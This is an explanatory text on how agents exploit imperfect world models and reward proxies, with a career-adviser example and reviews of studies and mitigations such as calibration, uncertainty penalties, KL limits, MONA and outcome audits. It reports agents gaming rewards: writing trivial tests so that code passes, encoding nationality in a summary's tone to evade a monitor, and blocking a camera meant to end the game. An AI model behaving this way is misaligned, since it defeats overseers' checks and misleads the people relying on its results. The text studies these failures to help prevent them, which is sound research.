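Machine-learning researchers use the term *performative prediction* for forecasts that change the outcome they predict, as when an assistant directs thousands of people to apply for the same few hundred jobs. Economists have long known a version of this problem, the Lucas critique, in which policy rules derived from an estimated model can fail when people adapt to the policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) cites the critique as a parallel.

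Suppose 60% of bookkeeping students find jobs when hardly anyone takes the course, and the rate falls as more people compete for the same vacancies. If a share q of the assistant's users take it, the success rate is 0.60 − 0.40q. Care work leads to a job for 40% however many people choose it. In the first year, the predictor has only old records and forecasts 0.60 for bookkeeping, so the assistant recommends it to everyone. They all take the course, and only 20% find work. After retraining, the predictor forecasts 0.20, so the assistant recommends care work to everyone, and the few who still choose bookkeeping succeed 60% of the time. The next forecast is 0.60 again, because each forecast matches the previous year's success rate and doesn't account for how the assistant's recommendations will change the next one.

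The cycle stops if half the users take each course. Both courses then have a success rate of 0.40, the forecasts are accurate, and no user would do better by switching. But average success would be higher if only a quarter took bookkeeping, because 50% of them would find jobs and the average would be 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.425. An assistant that gives each user the course with the highest forecast would not keep that split, because bookkeeping would have the higher forecast for every user. Accurate forecasts for individuals therefore don't ensure the best average result when one assistant advises a large share of a labour market.

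Performative effects can also make a forecast more accurate. A user who hears that the chance of success is 60% may study harder than one who hears 30%, which helps make the forecast true. The predictor's record then looks better than its knowledge of courses and jobs would justify.

### Why every imperfect model ranks some policies wrongly

The harm in the three-course example comes from a wrong ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a *value inversion* as a pair of policies that a model ranks one way and reality ranks the other way. Let J(π) be the average discounted reward that policy π really earns, and Ĵ(π) what it earns in the model. Policies π and π′ form an inversion if

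J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

"Always recommend bookkeeping" and "always recommend web programming" are such a pair. The paper calls a world model exploitable if at least one such pair exists among the policies an agent could adopt.

Its main theorem covers sets of policies that contain some policy together with all small adjustments to its action probabilities. On such a set, every imperfect model is exploitable unless Ĵ ranks all the policies in the same order as J, or one of the two functions gives every policy the same value. The proof relies on J and Ĵ changing smoothly, which they do because both are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities. If their directions of steepest increase agree at every policy, the two functions rank all policies in the same order. If the directions disagree anywhere, some small adjustment raises Ĵ and lowers J, and the policies before and after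 it form an inversion.

Even a very good predictor can rank two assistants in the wrong order. Suppose it forecasts success rates of 0.50 for bookkeeping, 0.40 for care work and 0.31 for web programming, and its only error is that the last figure should be 0.30. The three courses are still in the right order. One assistant always recommends care work, and another recommends bookkeeping 48% of the time and web programming 52% of the time. Their true success rates are 0.400 and 0.396, but their predicted rates are 0.400 and 0.401, so the second assistant scores higher although it is slightly worse.

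The theorem still applies when the agent is restricted to the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best, or to the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in a given situation. Restricting the agent to a short list of policies can help, but the paper shows that world models are still harder to make safe than reward functions. For a finite list and a correct world model, there is always some imperfect reward function that causes no inversions, apart from degenerate cases. With a correct reward function, however, an imperfect world model that causes no inversions may not exist, even outside such cases.

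### The safe horizon

The inversion in the last example costs users 0.4 percentage points, which a developer might accept. The paper therefore also asks when a model can have no inversion larger than a tolerance ε, meaning one in which reality prefers π by more than ε while the model prefers π′ by more than ε. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. Let δ be the model's largest transition error, which is the most by which it misjudges the probability of any set of next states, in the worst combination of state and action. With a discount factor γ, the *effective horizon* 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that count. No inversion exceeds ε if the effective horizon is at most

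H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For ε = 1 this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A transition error of δ = 0.01 then allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, and δ = 0.0001 allows 101, so reducing the error a hundredfold extends the safe horizon only about ninefold. A tolerance of ε = 1 equals the largest possible reward for one step, or 9% of the highest possible total over an effective horizon of 11 steps. A stricter tolerance of ε = 0.1 cuts the safe horizon at δ = 0.01 to 3.7 steps.

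The formula is hard to apply to an assistant. It covers finite sets of states and actions, and it assumes that the agent observes the state fully, whereas an assistant knows only what the user has mentioned. It also depends on the simulator's worst error in any situation, so a simulator that predicts ordinary careers almost perfectly but is badly wrong about one rare situation has a large δ and a short safe horizon. Nobody could check every situation to rule out such an error. Beyond the safe horizon, a large inversion is possible but not certain. The bound is tight, meaning that some models reach it, but a typical model may do much better.

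The main theorem is similarly limited, since it proves that an inversion exists but not that training will find it. A language model's space of policies is huge, and training might never come near most inversions. Experiments are needed to show whether it finds harmful ones in practice.

### An agent that won only in its learned game

In the classic demonstration, *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games played with random moves and trained a network on them to predict the next moment of the game and whether the player would die. Then they trained a small controller entirely inside the network's simulation of the game and tested it in the real game.

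In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters in the learned game from firing. If a fireball began to form, certain movements made it vanish. These movements have no such effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually succeeds by visiting states unlike the training data, where the model is wrong. They add that the controller could read the model's internal state, which made it easier to find movements that disrupted the predictions.

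They varied the temperature of the learned game, which sets how random its predictions are:

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random player survives 210 steps in the real game, so the controller with the nearly perfect score of 2,086 had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the learned game never fire, whatever the controller does, so it had no need to search for an error and no reason to learn to dodge. Its score is therefore a poor measure of exploitation, though it is often used as one. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence that optimisation finds errors, but Ha and Schmidhuber give no separate score for them.

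### Curves of proxy and true reward

Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward changes as optimisation continues. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90% of the labels. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the responses of a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy, using either PPO or *best-of-n*, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

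The proxy's score continued to rise, while the true score rose, peaked and fell. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues used the *KL divergence*, which measures how far a policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the original model. With d as the square root of this divergence, the true score follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants depend on the proxy. A larger α makes the true score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner. For example, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 responses. By d = 5, the true score has fallen back to where it started.

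Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed that it predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better true scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. In this experiment, a more capable policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than the smaller one did. It improved less from optimisation, but the gap between its proxy and true scores was almost the same, and its true score peaked at about the same distance.

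The simple version of the optimizer's curse cannot fully explain the downturn. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, true reward would keep rising with proxy reward, only more slowly. The proxies' errors must have been of another kind, such as heavy-tailed errors or errors that grow on unfamiliar responses.

Later work has extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) argues that the distance at which true reward peaks must depend on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, so developers should set the permitted distance accordingly.

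The experiments behind these curves all use another model's judgement as the ground truth. This makes them affordable, but they can't detect mistakes that the judging model shares with the proxy. They also don't measure the delayed outcome, because the judging model rates the text without any information about what happened to the person who followed it.

### Measurements from 2026

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, tracked a collapse of this kind using results from real games. The policy controlled one team in a computer game where two teams of five heroes fight over towers. It trained only in simulated episodes of 1,400 time steps, with a learned world model simulating all 206 units. After every update, the policy played 60 real games on each side of the map against a fixed opponent. The policy received no reward from these games, though the world model continued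 to learn from other recent games the policy had played.

On the side where winning was possible, the policy improved to about 30 wins in 60 and then dropped to between 0 and 8 within four to six updates. This happened repeatedly in two runs, which together needed nine restarts, although one run's learning rate was six times the other's. During a collapse in the slower run, Kieto compared real wins with the available measurements:

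| Measurement | Correlation with real wins |
|---|---|
| Reward in the simulation | 0.23 |
| Experience points in the simulation | 0.29 |
| Deaths in the simulation | 0.16 |
| Randomness of the policy | −0.37 |
| Kills in real games | 0.84 |
| Deaths in real games | 0.82 |

In the real game, deaths and wins both fell because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The simulator gave too much experience for safe play, and the reward penalised deaths, so avoiding fights scored well in simulation. No measurement in the simulation showed that the policy was losing real games.

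Kieto also checked an early version of the world model. On games like those it had learned from, the model predicted about the right number of tower falls, and 71% of the falls it predicted happened. On 100 games by the final policy, it predicted 1.79 times the real number, and only 29% of the predicted falls happened. After 200 time steps, its errors in hero and tower health were larger than those of a rule that predicts no change. These games come from a later policy, so the test does not isolate the errors behind the collapse. But it does show that accuracy on old games was a poor guide to accuracy on the new policy's games, and that the error in tower falls was in the policy's favour.

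Training data probably explain part of this pattern. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a video world model with 350 million parameters on 200 tasks and found that its errors cluster in situations that are rare in the data. The predicted video still looks smooth and plausible. In one kind of error, the model redraws an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data, and all its later predictions take place in the wrong maze. An agent that changes its behaviour enters rare situations more often, and a rater watching the simulation sees no sign that anything is wrong.

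These models are small and specialised. Kieto's world model has 0.66 million parameters, each main run was done only once, and all games were against one opponent, so the errors may differ in size in a language model that forecasts careers. The closest evidence for language models comes from LOGIGEN's agent and the assistant in the shop experiments, both of which also declined in ways their training scores didn't show. Kieto could see the collapse because 60 real games take little time, but a developer of a career adviser would have only the simulator's figures during the first year.

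## Ways to limit exploitation and what they cost

A developer can correct the forecasts with real results, give uncertain forecasts less weight, limit how far training follows them, or wait for some outcomes before updating the model. All four have drawbacks, and correcting and waiting are impossible if nobody ever observes the true outcome.

### Running the proposals that the agent now prefers

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a language model to propose better ways of training other language models. The true outcome of a proposal is how much it improves the new model, which can only be measured with a full training run. For a model with 486 million parameters, one run takes about 45 hours on a single B200 GPU. Reinforcement learning with 100 updates, 32 situations per update and 8 proposals per situation would require scoring 25,600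 proposals. Doing a full training run for each would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost over $16 million.

Their method, LM2LM, scores the proposals with a research world model instead. This is the language model GPT-6 Sol with past experimental results in its prompt, a type of predictor that ranked experiments fairly well in the tests described earlier. Lin and colleagues split what they want to improve into two parts:

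average real gain = average predicted gain + average of (real gain − predicted gain)

All three averages are over the current policy's proposals. The last is the average forecast error with its sign reversed, and training on the predicted gain leaves it out.

*On-policy calibration* corrects the predictor with real outcomes of actions that the current policy prefers. Lin and colleagues started with 100 real results in the predictor's prompt. After training steps 16, 40 and 64, they ran some of the current policy's highest-rated proposals and added 31, 38 and 31 results to the prompt. The predictor's weights never changed. By step 96, the policy had made roughly 24,600 proposals, with rewards based on 200 real runs that took about 2,760 GPU-hours.

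They then tested the trained model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 78 situations from ten tasks kept out of training. Each system made four proposals per situation. The gains below come from real runs, and higher is better. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte for autoregressive models, which write text one token at a time, and in hundredths of a nat per token for diffusion models, which fill in masked text.

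| System making the proposals | Mean gain, autoregressive | Harmful proposals | Mean gain, diffusion | Harmful proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.94 | 70.4% | −4.18 | 59.7% |
| The same with 300 real results in its prompt | 4.04 | 40.8% | 4.03 | 13.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 52.5% | 1.98 | 38.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 real results | 6.15 | 29.6% | 4.94 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained with LM2LM | 17.06 | 39.2% | 7.10 | 7.6% |

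The trained model therefore made better proposals on average than the larger model that had scored it. The autoregressive gain is uneven, though, and much of it comes from the Qwen3 family. Without that family, the trained model's lead shrinks to 4.42 against 3.09 for the best alternative. On the NanoChat family, its proposals made results slightly worse on average (−1.89).

### A predictor that became worse than guessing

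To find out what calibration contributed, Lin and colleagues trained a second model with a predictor that kept its first 100 results throughout. They extended both runs to 128 steps and ran the proposals to check each predictor's rankings. The fixed predictor ranked 72% of pairs correctly at step 16 but only 37% at step 128, below the 50% expected from guessing. Among the proposals its scores would have reinforced, the share that were actually worse than their group's average rose from 18% to 55%. The calibrated predictor still ranked 61% of pairs correctly at step 128.

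The two policies had learned to make different proposals by then, so one set might have been harder to rank. That can't be the whole explanation, because in a further test on the same proposals from step 128, the predictor ranked 44% of pairs correctly with its original records and 61% with the updated ones.

A forecaster's accuracy can fall below chance because training changes the mix of proposals it has to rank. Suppose half the proposals in a group contain a change that the forecaster overrates, and the other half are sound. The forecaster will rank the overrated proposal first in every pair that has one of each, although it might still rank most ordinary proposals correctly.

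One change to NanoChat's training altered how much text the model processes per update. The original records contained no example of this change, and the predictor gave it rewards between 0.7 and 1.25 when its real reward was about −1.46. With fixed records, the change grew from about 30% of NanoChat proposals to 79% by step 64. In the calibrated run, the first round tested seven proposals that used the change, and five made the model worse. The predictor then scored the change at −1.66, and its share of proposals fell to 8%.

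The choice of proposals to run also mattered. Picking them at random from the current policy reduced the autoregressive gain from 17.06 to 10.84. The first random batch missed the NanoChat change but included a change to another model family that happened to help on one task, and the predictor began to overrate that change elsewhere. A predictor with 200 fixed results, chosen without regard to the current policy, led to a gain of 14.76. More data therefore accounts for some of LM2LM's success. Lin and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

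Running only the highest-rated proposals can't correct forecasts that are too low, because when the predictor rates a good idea too low, training makes the idea rarer and nobody runs it. The method also needs outcomes that arrive between training rounds. The 200 runs took under two hours each on average, but three rounds of calibration for the career assistant would take three years.

### Rescaling forecasts with a sample of real results

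WMRL, a method from Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, corrects the predicted scores without changing what the predictor knows. The agent writes programs for machine-learning competitions, and a frozen language model predicts how each program would score. Training also runs the programs in about 10% of the groups. For these it has both numbers, and it models the difference as

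predicted score = real score + b + ξ

where b is an error that would remain after averaging many predictions for the same program, and ξ is random noise. At every step, WMRL fits a *monotone map* from predicted to real scores. Such a map can stretch or compress the scale, but can never give a lower value to a higher forecast. It can correct a predictor that is always 20 points too generous, or one that exaggerates the differences between good and bad programs.

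A monotone map cannot reverse a wrong ranking. In the three-course example, the forecasts are 0.40 for care work, 0.50 for bookkeeping and 0.60 for web programming, while the true success rates are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30. With equal numbers of observations, the best-fitting monotone map assigns 0.40 to all three courses. Training would stop favouring web programming but would not favour bookkeeping, the course with the highest true success rate. LM2LM's corrected predictor could lower only the web programming forecast, because a new result in the prompt is labelled with its action.

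Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the harm from b disappears as training continues. These conditions must exclude lasting errors in ranking, because the map cannot remove them. When such errors last, only the groups with real scores push training in the right direction. WMRL gives these groups extra weight, which grows as the corrected forecasts get worse. At the end of the warm-up phase, each counts twice as much as an ordinary group, so if they make up 10% of groups, they carry about 18% of the total weight. For them to carry half, the mean squared error of the forecasts would have to grow to eight times its warm-up level.

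In experiments, WMRL cut training for an agent with 9 billion parameters from 1,174 to 349 GPU-hours. On unfamiliar competitions, the agent reached an average leaderboard percentile of 21.6, compared with 18.8 after training on real scores alone and 16.1 after training on uncorrected predictions. Mixing real and predicted scores without corrections gave 16.8, so the corrections were useful. It is less clear why WMRL beat training on real scores, since in theory it should only approach the same optimum. The difference could be due to chance, as the main comparison has no error margins.

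WMRL, like LM2LM, needs a steady supply of true outcomes. Without them there is nothing to fit the map to.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

A developer without new outcomes can still make the agent avoid actions that the predictor knows little about. The usual method is to train with

r̂ − λu

where r̂ is the predicted reward, u is an estimate of its uncertainty, and λ sets how cautious the agent should be. This is a *lower confidence bound*, a value that the true outcome should usually exceed. To estimate u, developers often train an *ensemble*, several predictors with different starting weights or different samples of the data, and measure how much they disagree.

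Suppose five predictors rate web programming at 0.90, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30. The average is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.20. They rate bookkeeping at 0.52, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48, with an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of about 0.01. If the score is the average minus λ times the standard deviation, and λ = 1, web programming scores 0.40 and bookkeeping scores 0.49. The assistant now recommends bookkeeping, which is the better choice.

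Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, applied this idea to *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records without new trials. MOPO subtracts a penalty of this form from the reward at each simulated step. MOReL ends the simulation with a very low reward when the agent enters a situation where its models disagree too much. Both come with guarantees that the agent's real performance will not fall far below its simulated performance, but these hold only if the uncertainty estimate does not understate the model's real error.

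Disagreement within an ensemble does not reveal errors that all its members share. The error of predictor k can be written as c + dₖ, where c is common to all the predictors and dₖ is specific to k. The spread of the forecasts depends only on the dₖ. If all five predictors were trained on records from a hiring boom, they might rate web programming at 0.62, 0.61, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.58. The spread is the same as for bookkeeping, so the penalty is the same, and web programming ranks higher whatever the value of λ. Adding more predictors trained on those records would give a more precise estimate of the same wrong number. Varying a simulator's replies, as LOGIGEN did, has the same limit.

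Even when the ensemble works, the penalty also discourages good recommendations that have little data behind them. A new apprenticeship that leads to a job for 65% of users will have few past records, so the predictors will disagree about it and the assistant will rarely recommend it. Few new records will then accumulate, and the evidence for recommending it will stay weak. A developer can compute the penalty even if true outcomes never arrive, but could not check whether u was large enough.

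### Staying close to the starting policy

Another approach leaves the forecasts alone and limits how strongly training can pursue them. The most common form is a *KL penalty*, which uses the measure of distance between policies introduced in the previous section. Training maximises

E[r̂] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀), with KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₐ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a))

where π₀ is the starting policy, π is the trained one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this formula gives each action a probability proportional to π₀(a) × exp(r̂(a)/β). For an assistant that starts by recommending at random, this is the rule behind the earlier example with ten courses, with t = 1/β. Of the values shown there, β = 0.1 gives the highest true success. Predicted success keeps rising as the penalty weakens, so a developer who saw only the forecasts would have no reason to stop at 0.1.

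Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) object in *MONA* that this distance has no direct connection to how dangerous a change is or how hard it is to supervise. In the ten-course example, moving from random advice to "always bookkeeping" has the same KL divergence as moving to "always web programming": ln 10, or about 2.3. The penalty also doesn't protect against errors that the starting policy already makes. If that policy learned to prefer programming courses from text that praises them, staying close to it preserves the preference.

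*Early stopping* limits how far the agent moves from its starting model by ending training sooner. In experiments with reward models, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect on the true score as stopping early. With either method, the developer needs a few true outcomes to choose the right strength, and otherwise has to guess. Caution lowers performance because the agent also gives up improvements that the forecasts got right. LM2LM found that calibration can help without a KL penalty, but it did not test the two together.

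### Rewarding each step by what an overseer expects

A shorter planning horizon gives errors fewer steps in which to build up, as the safe-horizon formula shows. Farquhar and colleagues shorten it to one step, using an overseer's judgement to supply the foresight that the agent loses. They call this Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward plus all expected later rewards. MONA credits it with

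r^I + r^A

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A, the approval, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer has to decide without seeing what the action leads to.

MONA targets exploits that need several steps. For example, the career assistant might help the user define a "suitable job" in its first conversation, and a later survey will measure success by that definition. A vague definition such as "any office work" makes the survey more likely to record success. Ordinary training would reward the first conversation for the better survey results. Under MONA, suggesting the vague definition earns extra reward only if the overseer thinks it will help the user.

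Farquhar and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash to test a close parallel. The model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned reward if the code passed those tests. A second model scored the tests for correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA used the same rewards but did not credit the tests for the code's later success. Its agent earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. The pattern appeared across ten repetitions of each method. The prompts told the model to be a bad programmer because it otherwise solved these problems too well to show any improvement.

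In a second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more harshly for English applicants than for Welsh ones. A monitor checking for mentions of nationality rarely flagged the summaries. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent could without using nationality, and changing the nationality in an application did not affect its performance.

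A small grid game showed how the horizon and the quality of foresight interact. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera was supposed to end the game after the first box. With a long horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score twice. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, it did the task as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

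An agent trained with MONA misses good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that expert players first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. They prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval matches the value of acting optimally afterwards, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval matches the value of continuing as the expert would. In practice, performance depends on how well the overseer forecasts. In January 2025 they did not recommend MONA for existing systems, because they expected developers to be able to detect and fix exploits in other ways.

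The approval must also not depend on observed results. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model completed the task after each summary, and the result determined the approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a warning about RLHS, which shows raters simulated consequences. They argue that for very capable systems, a forecast by the overseer is safest, a forecast from a prediction market or research team is less safe, and simulated outcomes are the least safe of the three. This ranking rests mainly on argument and has had little testing.

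RLHS and MONA address different problems. The simulated consequences in RLHS help when a single persuasive answer misleads the rater, which MONA cannot prevent. If an overseer overrates web programming, they will approve of recommending it, and MONA will train the assistant to recommend it. MONA needs no true outcomes, so it still works where nobody records them. But it does not correct the overseer's forecast errors, and it needs steps small enough for the overseer to judge.

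### Filling in rewards when events resolve

Some outcomes arrive soon enough to train on directly. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to forecast public events, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a given range. The system collects about 2,000 suitable questions a day from 72 websites and keeps around 500. At 20:00 the agent searches the web and gives a probability for each event, and the system saves the whole attempt. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the results, calculates the rewards, and updates the agent from the saved attempts. It excludes questions whose results are not yet available from training.

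Three open models improved in accuracy and calibration over successive rounds. Han and colleagues needed no stand-in for real outcomes, but only because they chose questions they expected to resolve within a day. Dropping unresolved questions could also distort training if they differ from the rest. For example, the career changers who are hardest to reach after a year may be those whose courses went badly.

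Forecasting has another advantage over advice. One result can score several attempts at the same question, because the weather in Dallas does not depend on the forecast. With career advice, each result applies only to the course the user took. A career assistant could still store its conversations and fill in the rewards a year later, but it would be learning from advice given by a much earlier version of itself.

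In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue against using outcomes to reward forecasters, even once the outcomes are known. Many events take weeks or months to resolve, and poor reasoning can produce a correct prediction by luck. In 150 attempts at 30 questions, attempts with reasoning errors predicted the outcome correctly about as often as those without, though 30 questions are too few to rule out a real difference. They therefore had a language model that did not know the outcome score how the agent searched, weighed evidence and revised its probabilities.

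Later outcomes suggest that rewarding sound reasoning helped. Chai and colleagues measured the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, for which lower is better. Training on the reasoning scores with PPO improved the Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151 on 229 resolved questions from ForecastBench, and from 0.162 to 0.147 on 126 questions from the betting site Polymarket. Training with GRPO on the same reasoning scores reached only 0.160 on the Polymarket questions. A reward for sound reasoning is still a stand-in for real outcomes, since an agent could learn to write reasoning that merely looks careful. Chai and colleagues needed resolved events to measure how much their agents had improved.

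### How many outcomes an audit needs

A developer who can't wait for every outcome can follow up a random sample of users and compare the results with the forecasts. LM2LM got a lot of information from about 30 runs per round because repeating an experiment gives nearly the same result. A single user's job a year after taking a course is much noisier evidence about the course.

Suppose the predictor gives a group of users a 60% chance of a job, but only 50% find one, so the average forecast error is b = 0.10. A yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation σ of at most 0.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting the error, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the developer needs about

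n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/b² = 1.96/b²

outcomes, or 196 in this case. Halving the error that the audit should detect makes it four times as large:

| Average forecast error | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 22 |
| 0.10 | 196 |
| 0.05 | 784 |
| 0.02 | 4,900 |

Exploitation may be hard to see in an average over all users. If the assistant overrates one course by 0.30 and recommends it to 5% of users, the average error is only 0.015, and a purely random audit would need about 8,700 outcomes to detect it. Following up 22 users who took that course would be enough to detect the 0.30 error. The developer doesn't know in advance which course to check, but can sample more heavily from courses that have the highest forecasts or that the assistant has recently begun to favour. The developer still needs a smaller random sample to catch errors elsewhere and estimate the overall average.

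A larger audit is still biased if the users who reply have different outcomes from those who don't. Suppose half the users in the first example have jobs, and 70% of them answer the survey but only 50% of the others do. Then 0.35/(0.35 + 0.25) = 58% of those who reply will have jobs, and the forecast of 60% will look almost right however many users the developer contacts. Employment records would avoid this problem where users consent and the law allows access.

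Checking a ranking takes more outcomes than checking one forecast. To detect a difference of 0.10 between bookkeeping and care work, the developer needs about 392 users on each course. The two groups must also be comparable, which usually means choosing the course at random for some users who are suited to both. For those users, the developer cannot always recommend the course that appears better.

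The results will also come from an older version of the assistant, since the developer will probably have updated it several times within the year. They still apply where the latest version recommends the same courses to similar users, but they cannot show whether the forecast for a newly favoured course is accurate. The developer can cap how many users receive these untested recommendations until the first outcomes are in, but this delays wider access to a good new course by a year.
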